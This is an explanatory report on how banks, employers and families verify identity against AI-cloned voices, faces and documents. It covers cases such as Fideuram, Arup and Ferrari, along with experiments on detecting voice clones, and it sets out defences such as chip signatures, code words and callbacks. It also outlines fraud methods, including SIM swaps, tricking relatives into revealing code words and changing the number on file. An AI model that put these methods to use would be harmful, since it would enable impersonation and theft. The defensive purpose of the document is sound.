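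The bank can also send a notice to an address or phone number that it has confirmed independently, which gives the real Anna a chance to object. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* require this notice at every level. At level 2, a service may also post a code to the applicant's home and ask for it back. NIST thinks this works reasonably well against mass attacks, because post is slow and each fake customer needs a real address. But a relative, or a thief who redirects Anna's mail, could intercept the letter.

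After enrolment, the bank watches the account for warning signs that don't depend on how realistic the original passport picture was. FinCEN's examples include a log-in from an unexpected place, a burst of payments from a new account, money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and several accounts that seem to act together.

FinCEN also found that banks often discovered AI-made documents when they rechecked a customer's enrolment papers. Some ran an image search and found the customer's face in an online gallery of computer-generated people. FATF describes a bank that asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises and noticed that the background closely resembled a forgery from an earlier customer. Criminals who want many accounts cheaply tend to reuse material, so a bank can find the repeats by comparing customers. FATF expects this to become harder, since criminals could train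 software on ordinary customers' transactions to imitate them.

These discoveries also mean that the first check failed. FinCEN says criminals have opened accounts with identities that banks suspect were made with AI, and that reports of suspected deepfakes rose from 2023 into 2024. In 2026 FATF said the misuse of AI in crime involving virtual assets, including deepfakes and synthetic identities, was growing at scale. This is good evidence that the attacks work, but it does not show how often, because fakes that banks never notice go uncounted.

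### Checking the signature instead of the picture

A modern passport has a chip that holds the printed details, the photograph and a digital signature. The issuing state computes the signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a forger changes one letter of the name or swaps the photograph, the signature no longer matches the data. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of a passport, but it cannot compute the signature without the secret key. Most newer phones can read the chip, so the check works remotely.

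The benefit depends on what the bank reads. Under NIST's requirements, a passport counts as superior evidence only if the service verifies the signature and traces it to an issuer it trusts. If the service only photographs the passport, the passport counts as strong evidence at best.

A valid signature proves that a state issued these details with this photograph, but not that Anna is the person holding the passport. NIST therefore requires a second step, such as a face comparison or a code sent by mail, even after the chip has passed. An impostor can no longer put their own face on Anna's document, but a thief who has her passport can still try a face swap and an injected video.

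Digital credentials address part of this remaining problem. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, issued with the American banking regulators in September 2026, describes a credential that is signed by its issuer, tied to one device, and unlocked with the holder's PIN, face or fingerprint. A mobile driving licence from an American state is one example. NIST lets a service accept the unlocked credential as proof of ownership without a selfie, so there is no video for an impostor to fake.

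The regulators allow but do not require banks to accept these credentials. NIST's *mDL to CIP Regulatory Mapping* describes a demonstration in which a bank accepts the state's signature in place of a paper document and separately confirms that the customer's tax number exists. However, Anna's signed licence does little to protect her if other banks will open an account in her name based on a photograph, because the impostor will go to one of them.

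Even where every bank checks signatures, some frauds remain possible:

- A thief can steal Anna's phone and learn the PIN. Or they can trick her into completing the check herself. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a criminal who poses as an employer and asks an applicant for identity papers.
- A corrupt official can issue a genuine document to the wrong person, and an honest one can make a mistake. In 2018 a member of Peng!, a German activist group, obtained a real passport with a photograph that blended two people's faces. The state had signed a misleading picture, and the signature was perfectly valid.
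- A willing account holder can pass every check honestly and then hand the account to a criminal. Better identity checks have no effect on this, because the person really is who they claim to be.

Some people don't have a signed document or a phone that can read one. NIST lets specially trained staff, or someone who knows the applicant, help in such cases.

### North Korean workers with American names

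Employers who hire remotely face the same problem as banks. North Korea's government has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs with foreign companies, often under stolen identities, and takes most of their pay. Many work from China or Russia.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist social engineering, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one of them as a software engineer. It had held four video interviews, compared the applicant's face with the photograph on the application, and run a background check. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the background check was clean because the name belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 discovered the fraud when the new employee's laptop began loading malware. By its own account, it isolated the laptop within about half an hour and lost no data.

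Each of KnowBe4's checks worked as intended. The background check showed that the named American existed and had no criminal record, and the interviews showed that the person on screen looked like the photograph. But the company had not confirmed that the person on screen was the American in the records. A bank makes that connection by matching a selfie to a signed passport photograph.

These workers also need someone in the country where they claim to live. Christina Chapman, an American, kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that workers abroad could control them over the internet and appear to be in the United States. US prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Employers therefore have weaker evidence of a new employee's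 location than they may think when they post a laptop to an American address and see it connect from there.

The FBI advises companies to do as much hiring and onboarding in person as they can. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back some in-person interviews. Impersonation was only part of the reason. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company wanted to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals, which is hard to judge remotely when an applicant can read out a chatbot's answers.

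A worker in north-east China cannot easily attend an interview in California, and a deepfake does not work in person. A paid stand-in could attend and then pass the job on to the worker. To prevent that, the employer has to check that the person they interviewed is the one doing the job, for example by handing over the laptop in person and comparing faces again later.

### What KYC can do about CEO fraud

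KYC would not have helped the finance clerk decide whether to believe the voice on the phone, because the bank's KYC records contain nothing about who called the clerk. The building firm is a genuine customer of the bank, and the clerk has authority to make payments. If the clerk sends the £40,000, the bank receives a valid instruction from the right person.

KYC also matters at the bank receiving the payment, because the impostor needs an account to collect the money. FinCEN found that criminals had used accounts opened with suspected AI-made identities to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including payments that victims had authorised themselves. Stronger enrolment checks would make such accounts harder to get.

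The impostor doesn't have to fake an identity, though. According to FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a growing number of schemes plan the laundering from the start. They use accounts in other people's names, trade existing accounts, and rely on networks of money mules, who let criminals move money through their accounts. A student who sells access to a real account for a few hundred pounds passed the know-your-customer (KYC) checks legitimately when opening it. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, said in *Proceeds of fraud* that fraudsters could still cash out too easily through mule accounts.

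Stricter enrolment probably raises the price of a mule account but may add little to the cost of each attempt. An impostor who calls a hundred firms can give them all the same account number until somebody reports it. A $2,000 account then adds only $20 to the cost of each call.

The receiving bank also has very little time to act. The Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, found that over half the money entering British mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. If the clerk pays at five on Friday and mentions it to the real director on Monday, the money has probably passed through several accounts by then. FATF now requires countries to be able to suspend payments and freeze money quickly. It also encourages confirmation of payee, which can catch an account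 that is supposed to belong to a building materials supplier but is in a student's name, even if the student's passport is genuine.

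## Recognising a familiar voice or face

Banks can do little once the £40,000 has left the account, so a lot depends on whether the clerk spots a fake call. The clerk has worked with the director for six years, and someone who hears a voice every day may notice when it sounds slightly wrong. But working together for that long also makes the clerk more willing to do what the director asks, so they are probably more likely to go along with a fake they don't notice.

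### How recognition lowers people's guard

Recognising someone usually takes no deliberate effort. A clerk who answers the phone and hears what sounds like the director's voice concludes that the director is calling. The clerk then thinks about the request (which supplier, which account, whether there is enough money) and stops thinking about who is asking. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) summarises the reasoning as "I recognized my boss's voice on the phone, so I followed the instructions."

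The clearest experiment on this did not involve AI. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Tom Jagatic and colleagues collected the names of students' friends from social networking sites, then emailed students at Indiana University a link to a page that asked for their university username and password. When the message seemed to come from a friend, 72 per cent of 487 students entered a valid password, compared with 16 per cent of 94 students when it seemed to come from a stranger at the university.

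The fake message used only the friend's name and email address, yet students were four and a half times as likely to hand over their passwords. Curiosity may explain part of the gap, since people open links from friends for reasons unrelated to security, but an impostor still benefits from it. Knowing the friend well gave the students little protection because the message had no voice or face for them to check.

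Whether acquaintance protects someone therefore depends on two things at once:

*chance the fraud works = chance the target accepts the fake × chance the target then acts without another check*

Knowing a director's voice better could make a clerk easier to defraud if it also makes the clerk less likely to check a request. Suppose a clerk who barely knows the director accepts a cloned voice 80 per cent of the time and pays without checking in 20 per cent of those cases, so the fraud works 16 per cent of the time. If six years of acquaintance halve the first figure to 40 per cent but raise the second to 60 per cent, the fraud works 24 per cent of the time. Acquaintance would have to cut the first figure to below about 27 per cent to leave this clerk safer overall. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured both probabilities for the same people.

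### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram apparently fell for a copy of a voice he already knew. Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, and manages about €450 billion. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* broke the story in September. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells its account, and Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives a similar one from two unnamed sources.

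The chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender asked for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad and claimed that technical problems kept Intesa from paying directly. Molesini then got a call from someone who claimed to be Paolo Nastasi, the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, and offered to act as intermediary.

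Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised the timbre of his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). *Corriere* and Reuters' sources say the fraudsters had reproduced the voice with AI. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the call. Emails that seemed to come from his firm then gave the details of foreign companies and accounts. Molesini told the finance department to pay, and about €95 million went abroad.

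*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) adds details from a Milan court's seizure decree, though it is a weaker source than the others. On this account, Molesini did not recognise the number that the WhatsApp message came from, but the familiar tone and references persuaded him anyway. The fraudsters also wrote to Fideuram's head of finance, posing as the bank's own chief executive, to say that Molesini would soon be in touch about confidential transfers. Eleven payments went out over three days. On the third day, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money told Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious.

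Reuters' sources say that of the €95 million, about €53 million came back and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves roughly €6 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) put the recovered money at €59 million, which fits with €36 million missing, but the only recoveries it itemised were €13 million frozen in Portugal and "more than" €40 million blocked in China. Williams's figures are more precise and add up: €95.18 million sent, €42.57 million returned from Hong Kong, €13.1 million frozen in Portugal and about €39.5 million missing. The fraudsters had turned at least part of the missing money into cryptocurrency.

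A text from an unknown number is poor evidence that the chief executive wants €95 million moved, but the lawyer's voice seems to have made up for that. Once a lawyer Molesini knew appeared to be working on the deal, the message looked like the start of an ordinary transaction. Even if the voice had been genuine, it would have proved only that the lawyer was on the line. The lawyer might have been passing on instructions from an impostor who had fooled him too.

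Checking the chairman's identity more carefully would not have helped the head of finance either, because nobody was impersonating the chairman, Molesini, and he did want the payments made. An impostor who deceives a senior person can then use that person's real voice, phone and authority over subordinates.

It is hard to know how much the clone mattered. Il Giornale treats the cloned voice as a step up from earlier deceptions of large Italian companies, including one that cost the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) describes a $129 million series of frauds with the same standard plot, in which a fake chief executive hands the victim over to a fake lawyer. Molesini might have paid even without the clone, after a call from a stranger who made a convincing lawyer. Still, the method has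 evidently been used more than once, since Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that relied on cloned voices, one of about €24 million and one of about €2 million.

### Other frauds with a copied voice or face

Four other cases vary in how well the victim knew the person on the line.

| Case | Person imitated | Did the victim know them? | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Chief executive of its German parent company | Yes, and he recognised the accent and the "melody" of the voice | €220,000 |
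| Company whose case the UAE investigated, 2020 | A director | Yes, the manager recognised the voice | $35 million |
| Arup, 2024 | The chief financial officer and other colleagues | He recognised them as colleagues, but how well he knew them is not public | HK$200 million, about $25 million |
| Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary, 2025 | A former employee | Prosecutors do not say | Almost five years of the employee's salary |

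The evidence that AI was involved is uneven. *The Wall Street Journal* based its report of the 2019 case on the account of the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which believed that the caller had used voice-generating software, but nobody has published a recording. *Forbes* found the 2020 case in an American court filing, in which investigators from the United Arab Emirates said the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology. *Forbes* first described the victim as a bank manager in the UAE and later as the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company. He also had emails from the supposed director and from a lawyer, so he was not relying on the voice alone.

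The Hong Kong finance worker who paid out after the deepfaked video conference worked for Arup, a British engineering firm. According to Il Post, he was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction until he saw and heard people he took for colleagues. Ashraf says that the fraudsters had recorded the fake video in advance, and points out that interrupting the meeting to check who was there would have seemed unprofessional. Hong Kong police said that the employee introduced himself and then mainly received instructions, so the fakes did not have to converse much.

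The Telekom Malaysia case involves a face swap in an exit interview. According to *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan, three managers hid an employee's departure in 2020 and kept collecting his salary until May 2025. When they recorded that he had left, the human resources department in Malaysia asked to interview him. The managers allegedly found a stand-in, who used AI to look like the former employee when the department asked for a video call. The accusations are part of a larger case involving more than $20 million, and the defendants are presumed innocent. If the interviewers had never met the former employee, they were only checking the face on the call against his file, much as a bank checks a selfie.

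In the cases with a public account of the discovery, something other than the victim's judgement of the voice or face exposed the fraud. The head of the British energy firm refused a second payment because a promised refund had not arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number. The Arup employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. At Fideuram, the warning signs were in the payments.

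These cases do not show that people never hear the difference. They became news because the frauds succeeded, and the press rarely reports on a clerk who hears something odd and hangs up. One exception came in 2024, when a Ferrari executive grew suspicious of his chief executive's cloned voice, though he confirmed his suspicion by asking a personal question.

### What people can hear in a stranger's voice

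Experiments avoid this bias because researchers count the failures as well as the successes. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each. They tested 604 listeners, who presumably did not know any of the speakers.

About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The median listener said "same person" every time when both clips were real and came from one person, 83 per cent of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11 per cent of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices.

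Those medians, treated as rough rates, imply that the right person produces a match about nine times as often as a similar-sounding stranger, but only about 1.2 times as often as a clone. Recognising a voice is therefore still good evidence against a human mimic with no special talent, but it barely changes the odds if the likely impostor has cloning software.

The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time, knew that some were artificial, and had to say which. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones. Suppose one urgent payment call in a hundred uses a clone, and the clerk is as accurate as these listeners. The chance that the voice is a clone falls from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent if the clerk judges it real, and rises to a little under 2 per cent if the clerk judges it artificial. An odd-sounding voice is still worth checking, because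 a check takes a few minutes and the payment is large, but a normal-sounding voice is not much reason to skip the check.

The experiment may overstate or understate how well people judge voices on real calls. The listeners were concentrating on the voice, whereas a clerk late on a Friday may be thinking about a delivery stuck at the port. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and people judged longer clips more accurately. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

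Their own results give some reason to be cautious about that advice. In the two-clip task, listeners answered "same person" more often when the recordings were longer, across pairs with and without a clone. A longer call may help someone who is already wondering whether the voice is artificial, but reassure someone who is only wondering whose voice it is. In a follow-up, 30 listeners also judged longer clips more accurately, but the study was too small to separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

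Listeners did somewhat better in earlier experiments. Barrington and colleagues cite three in which people were right between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, all with less advanced clones. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which people spotted about 73 per cent of the fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly, which is discouraging for companies that hope to train staff to spot fakes.

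Average accuracy is lower across all kinds of deepfake. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on audio, video, images and text, and put human accuracy at about 55.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ashraf uses the same figure to argue that firms should stop relying on employees to spot fakes and change how they make decisions. The pooled figure mixes good fakes with bad ones and old software with new, so we can infer little from it about any particular call. But the experiments with recent, commercially available voice clones aren't much more encouraging.

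Voice-recognition software has been vulnerable too. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), 14 volunteers set up voice log-ins on the messaging app WeChat and then played the app synthetic copies of their own voices. Nine of them got into their accounts.

### Whether knowing the person helps

Most of these experiments leave out the clerk's one advantage, six years of hearing the director speak. There is good reason to think this familiarity matters. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins and colleagues (2011) gave people 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to make one pile for each person. British participants, who had never seen either woman, typically made seven or eight piles, while nearly all the Dutch participants, who knew the faces, made two.

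People who know a face have learned how much it changes with age, lighting and expression. Something similar presumably happens with voices, which is how the clerk can recognise the director through a heavy cold or a bad line. This skill could help expose a clone that gets the director's habits of speech wrong, but a clerk used to hearing the director on bad lines may also blame a small flaw in the clone on the connection.

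The direct evidence on voices mostly suggests that familiarity helps. In *Hello, It's Me*, fakes of unfamiliar speakers fooled about half the listeners, while fakes of famous speakers fooled about a fifth. But this result dates from 2021, when synthetic voices were much cruder and a listener who knew the original had more mistakes to notice. Famous voices are also a special case, because people have heard them often but have never talked with the speaker.

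*Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) comes closer to the clerk's situation. The researchers cloned a professor's voice and tested 102 people, some of whom knew him. They thought one group of students might have done well because they knew the voice, or because they tried harder. They also suspected some people had ignored the request to listen only once. The experiment cannot show which of these explains the result.

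Political speeches offer another indirect comparison. Barrington and colleagues mention a large study in which people distinguished real from fabricated speeches with at least 80 per cent accuracy when they had both video and sound, while some studies of unknown people talking on video found accuracy only slightly above chance. Most viewers of the speeches knew the politicians, but they also knew roughly what the politicians were likely to say, so some may have identified the fakes from their content.

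In the most careful comparison, *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of friends. Forty-seven of these friends and 47 strangers rated the voices for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance, with the friends rating both their own voices and each other's. Friends found the clones no more trustworthy than the recordings, and sometimes less. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher, possibly because cloning software smooths out accents and brings voices closer to what people like to hear.

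So friends seem to hear something that strangers miss. But the participants were rating voices and did not have to decide whether a caller was genuine. A clone that sounds slightly less trustworthy than the real friend may still pass as that friend. Ratings also rose as clones more closely resembled the original, which suggests that the friends' advantage will shrink as the software improves.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) also tested strangers' voices, and suggests that the same clones might be less convincing to people who know the speaker well. According to the paper, people remember the voices of partners and close friends in robust detail, but often get the voices of people they know only slightly wrong. This matters for CEO fraud because an employee may hear the chief executive only at a quarterly meeting and on the odd call. That is enough to recognise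 the voice and feel obliged to obey it, but perhaps not enough to notice a clone's mistakes.

If that is right, people are most at risk from imitations of someone they know only slightly. A stranger's voice would not persuade anybody, and a spouse's voice may be hard to copy well enough. Molesini knew the lawyer personally, but the reports do not specify how often they spoke. The known cases are consistent with this idea but are weak evidence for it, because criminals imitate senior executives mainly for their authority and because recordings of them are easy to find.

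### Close relatives and long conversations

There is less evidence about listeners who know a voice very well than about other listeners. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and a man demanding a ransom. She said she had never doubted that the voice was her daughter's. Within minutes, other people reached the daughter, who was safe on a ski trip, and DeStefano paid nothing. Nobody has established whether the voice was a clone, a recording of another girl, or an actor.

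A call like that gives even a parent very little by which to judge the voice. The victim hears a few seconds of crying before someone else takes over the phone. Crying sounds unlike normal speech, and a parent may not have heard their child cry for years and knows the voice mostly from calm speech. Fear also makes it hard to listen critically. A mother who could pick out a clone of her daughter's voice in a laboratory might well fail to do so on such a call. The voice-matching experiments cannot show whether she would, because their listeners had nothing to be afraid of.

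Another gap in the evidence concerns long live conversations. An impostor who talks for twenty minutes must get the pauses, jokes and reactions right as well as the timbre, which gives a close friend many chances to notice a mistake. But a friend who notices nothing wrong in that time could also become completely convinced, and tests with short clips cannot show which effect is stronger. Neither can the Arup case, where the meeting was pre-recorded and the fake colleagues avoided real conversation, or the Fideuram case, where reports do not give the length of the lawyer's call.

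In a good test, researchers would use a clone of someone's voice to phone that person's spouse, parent or colleague without warning, hold a live conversation and ask for something important. They would compare the results with calls from the real person and calls using cloned voices of people the listener hardly knows, and record whether the listener believed the caller and whether they checked before complying. Researchers would have trouble getting permission for this. Jagatic and colleagues ran a similar test, using forged emails to try to obtain passwords, and received angry complaints from students who had not agreed to take part.

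## Private questions, code words and calling back

Even if the clerk cannot tell a cloned voice from the director's, having known the director for six years still helps. The clerk can ask the caller about something they both remember, ask for a code word if they have agreed on one, or call back on the number the clerk already has for the director. A cloned voice alone will not pass any of these tests.

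### The question that ended the Ferrari call

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, sent by someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and asked for "utmost discretion" (Lepido, 2024, *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*).

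The executive then got a call from someone with a convincing version of Vigna's southern Italian accent, who said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. The caller said the deal might run into problems over China and needed a currency-hedge transaction. The executive thought the voice sounded faintly mechanical. He apologised and said he had to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

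Lepido relied on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives much the same account. The plot closely resembles the Fideuram fraud, which also involved a WhatsApp message from an unknown number and a secret deal. If Molesini had asked a similar question, he might have saved his bank a great deal of money.

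To pass, the impostor had to name the book, *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni. The question was good because the recommendation was only days old, so no old data leak could contain it, and because the title was hard to guess. Vigna could have answered in seconds. But if he had made the recommendation by email, anyone who had broken into either man's mailbox could have looked it up. If he had praised the book in public, the impostor could have searched for it while talking.

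Questions that people invent under pressure are often worse than this one. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. One woman described a caller who claimed to be her grandson. She told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. But she had revealed how many grandsons she had, and a bolder impostor who knew their names from Facebook would have had a one-in-three chance of picking one she would believe.

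A caller can also refuse to answer. An impostor would say "I'm about to board, just do it," and an impatient director might too. The question protects the firm only if the clerk treats a refusal as a failed check and holds the payment. A wrong answer is less conclusive, since the real director may have recommended four books that week and be thinking of a different one.

The bigger weakness is that somebody has to think of asking. The Ferrari executive was already suspicious when he asked his question. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that shared knowledge helps only people who recognise that a call is suspicious, which better deepfakes will make harder.

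### Why the banks' security questions failed

For years, banks asked customers for their mother's maiden name, their first pet or the city where they were born. These questions differ from the Ferrari question because a bank shares no memories with its customers. It had to pick questions that almost any customer could answer, record the answers at enrolment, and ask the same questions for years. This limited it to biographical facts, which relatives and old schoolfriends know and which turn up in public records.

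Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed 16 blind and partially sighted Americans about proving their identity to government services. One of them memorised false answers to security questions, because the true answers could be in an obituary or a public database. This is sensible, but a false answer is easier to forget. Oommen and Sharma say this risk of forgetting put another participant in danger of losing access to her Social Security account. She had already tried and failed several times to upload pictures of her identity card.

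Attackers could also guess the answers. Bonneau and colleagues analysed security questions at Google in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015) and found that an attacker with a single guess had roughly a one-in-five chance of naming an English-speaking user's favourite food. They also found that 40 per cent of English-speaking American users could not recall their answers when they needed them. People who know the customer guess better than strangers do. In an earlier experiment by Schechter, Brush and Egelman (*It's No Secret*, 2009), acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email passwords guessed 17 per cent of the answers.

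Security questions were even less secure because companies reused the same ones. A criminal who learns a customer's mother's maiden name from one company's leaked records can use it at every other company that asks for it, and the customer cannot change it. The Ferrari executive avoided this problem by making up a question on the spot, which he never had to use again.

### Code words

Two people can agree on a code word or phrase in a calm moment, preferably face to face, and memorise it. When one of them later receives an urgent request in the other's voice, they ask for the word and do nothing until they hear it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, advises people to avoid birthdays and pet names and to share the word in person or over an encrypted channel. A well-chosen word has no connection with anybody's life, so an impostor cannot find it by researching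 the family.

An impostor can still trick a family member into revealing the code word. Suppose a fraudster calls a father in his daughter's cloned voice, and the father asks for the code word. The fraudster hangs up, calls the daughter in the father's voice, and says, "I've just had a very odd call. What was our word again?" If she tells him, he can call the father back and give the word. Families can prevent this with a rule that the person who wants the money says the word, and the person who would pay never says it or gives hints.

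Every use also exposes the code word to anyone listening, so the family should choose a new one after a real emergency or a suspicious call. If they chose the word in a group chat, anyone who later hijacks one of their accounts could find it there. *CallShield* (2026) proposes a method similar to the cryptographic keys described earlier, in which contacts share a secret key offline and one phone proves to the other during a call that it holds the key. Nobody has to say the secret aloud, although a thief with the unlocked phone could presumably pass the check.

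People who have experienced a cloned call tend to like code words. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and called the other from what looked like a trusted number. Participants found the combination of voice and number highly persuasive, and a code word was the only immediate defence they saw against fake family emergencies. Many people in LaRubbio and colleagues' focus groups had already agreed on a code word. One of Oommen and Sharma's interviewees said her family chose one after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call.

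Most families have not agreed on a code word. For *Face Value* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026. It found that 81 per cent worry about someone stealing their family's likeness, but only 18 per cent have created a family code word. Malwarebytes sells protection against scams, so it benefits from reporting widespread worry, but it has no obvious reason to understate how many people have created code words.

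No one knows how many of that 18 per cent could remember the word in an emergency. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the voice-clone experiments described earlier, warns in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* that people easily forget these words because they rarely use them, and he recommends rehearsing them. Forgetting is dangerous mainly because families are likely to excuse it. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter sobbing that she can't remember the word is likely to let it go, even if the caller is an impostor.

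Some frauds give the target no chance to use a code word. Jennifer DeStefano, who received the ransom call, would have learned little from a missing code word, because a real kidnapper might not let a child say one. She found out that the call was a fraud because other people reached her daughter.

### Calling back

Contacting the daughter is a form of callback, which means ending the exchange and reaching the supposed caller or sender through a number or address already on file. The clerk promises to ring back, hangs up, calls the director on the number in the company directory, and asks whether the director wants £40,000 sent to a new account.

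By calling back, the clerk tests whether the first caller controls the director's phone, so it doesn't matter how closely that caller resembled the director. An impostor with a perfect clone fails unless they can answer the director's phone, and the real director passes even with a heavy cold.

Calling back is a much more reliable check than caller ID, because an impostor can make the director's number appear on the clerk's screen without controlling that number. If the clerk hangs up and dials the number listed in the directory, the network connects the call to the real director's phone.

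All of this depends on where the number came from. If the caller supplies it, the clerk learns only that the caller can be reached at that number. In a case from the annual payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate finance staff, someone posing as a client emailed a company new bank details, and staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email (AFP, 2026). The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to update the details properly, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, staff sent a wire transfer, which bounced because the fraudulent account could not accept wires. Staff spoke to the real client only after that.

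An impostor who wants to survive a proper callback has to get hold of the channel or change the record of it. There are several ways to do this:

- Persuade the phone company to move the director's number to a new SIM card, usually by pretending to be a customer who has lost a phone. The clerk's callback is then only as strong as the phone company's own identity check.
- Take over a mailbox, if the firm confirms requests by email. In another case in AFP's survey, a scammer who controlled a key supplier's mailbox sent false invoices, which went through every normal approval step. The scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and staff entered it before the treasury department could confirm it.
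- Change the number on file first. A polite note in March about the director's "new mobile" attracts little attention, and the request for money can wait until May.

A callback also has to go to the right person. At Fideuram, a call to Molesini would have changed nothing, because he believed the transfers were legitimate. The useful callback was from Molesini to Messina, the chief executive whose name was on the first message.

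Calling back can delay honest requests when nobody answers. Some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants said that calling a relative would not help if they couldn't reach the relative immediately. An impostor can exploit this by posing as a company director while the real one is on a plane. The firm must then either delay a payment that may be genuine or skip the check when an impostor most wants it skipped.

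### Whether staff make the call

Nearly every large American company says it uses callbacks. AFP surveyed 465 treasury professionals in January 2026, and 94 per cent said their organisation verifies transfer requests by calling an authorised contact at the payee on a number from official records. Of those organisations, 63 per cent rated the practice very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures in the survey. Only 42 per cent use passcodes known to both parties in a wire transfer, the business equivalent of a code word, and 52 per cent of those rated them very effective.

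These are managers' descriptions of policy, though, and they don't show whether staff follow it when they are rushed. One respondent to the previous year's survey, AFP (2025), described staff who received a spoofed email and changed a payee's bank details without following internal controls. The company wired money to the fraudsters and got it back from China several weeks later. In another case, a bank asked a company's treasury department to verify a wire. Treasury staff started all the company's wires themselves, so they knew at once that this one was fraudulent.

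No good study shows how often employees skip a callback when someone senior is pressing them, though presumably some do. Calling back implies that the employee doubts the boss's identity, and the Ferrari executive felt he had to apologize before checking. A rule that applies to every request removes most of the insult, because the employee no longer has to accuse anyone. The boss can help by thanking employees who call back, especially when the request turns out to be real.

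AFP also recommends setting clear policies on how long payments normally take and closely examining anything urgent. If every payment to a new account waits until the next working day, an impostor gains much less by rushing the clerk.

### Confirming a developer's key over video

The organisation behind kernel.org, which hosts development of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), has a written procedure that uses acquaintance to vet applicants for developer accounts. Applicants need a cryptographic key that at least two existing account holders have signed, as part of a wider web of trust. The organisation requires this because an attacker who obtained a developer's account could try to insert malicious code into software that runs on a very large number of computers.

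As with a passport chip, the signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A colleague signs a developer's public key to certify that it belongs to that developer. The instructions in *Getting a kernel.org account* explain that a signature means "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity", and that the aim is not to check government papers.

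Developers usually sign keys when they meet, for example at conferences. If they can't, kernel.org accepts a video call with signers who have either met the applicant before or worked with them for some time. The call goes as follows:

1. The applicant sends the public key to the signers beforehand.
2. On the call, the signers establish who the applicant is, either by appearance or by chatting about work they have done together, such as code the applicant submitted or discussions they had. The instructions tell signers to insist on a webcam, and warn that kernel accounts are valuable enough for attackers to try deepfakes.
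3. Once satisfied, the signers ask the applicant to read the key's fingerprint aloud. This is a short string of characters that software computes from the key, and a different key gives a different string.
4. Each signer compares what they hear with the fingerprint of the file they received. If the two match, they end the call, sign the key and email it back.

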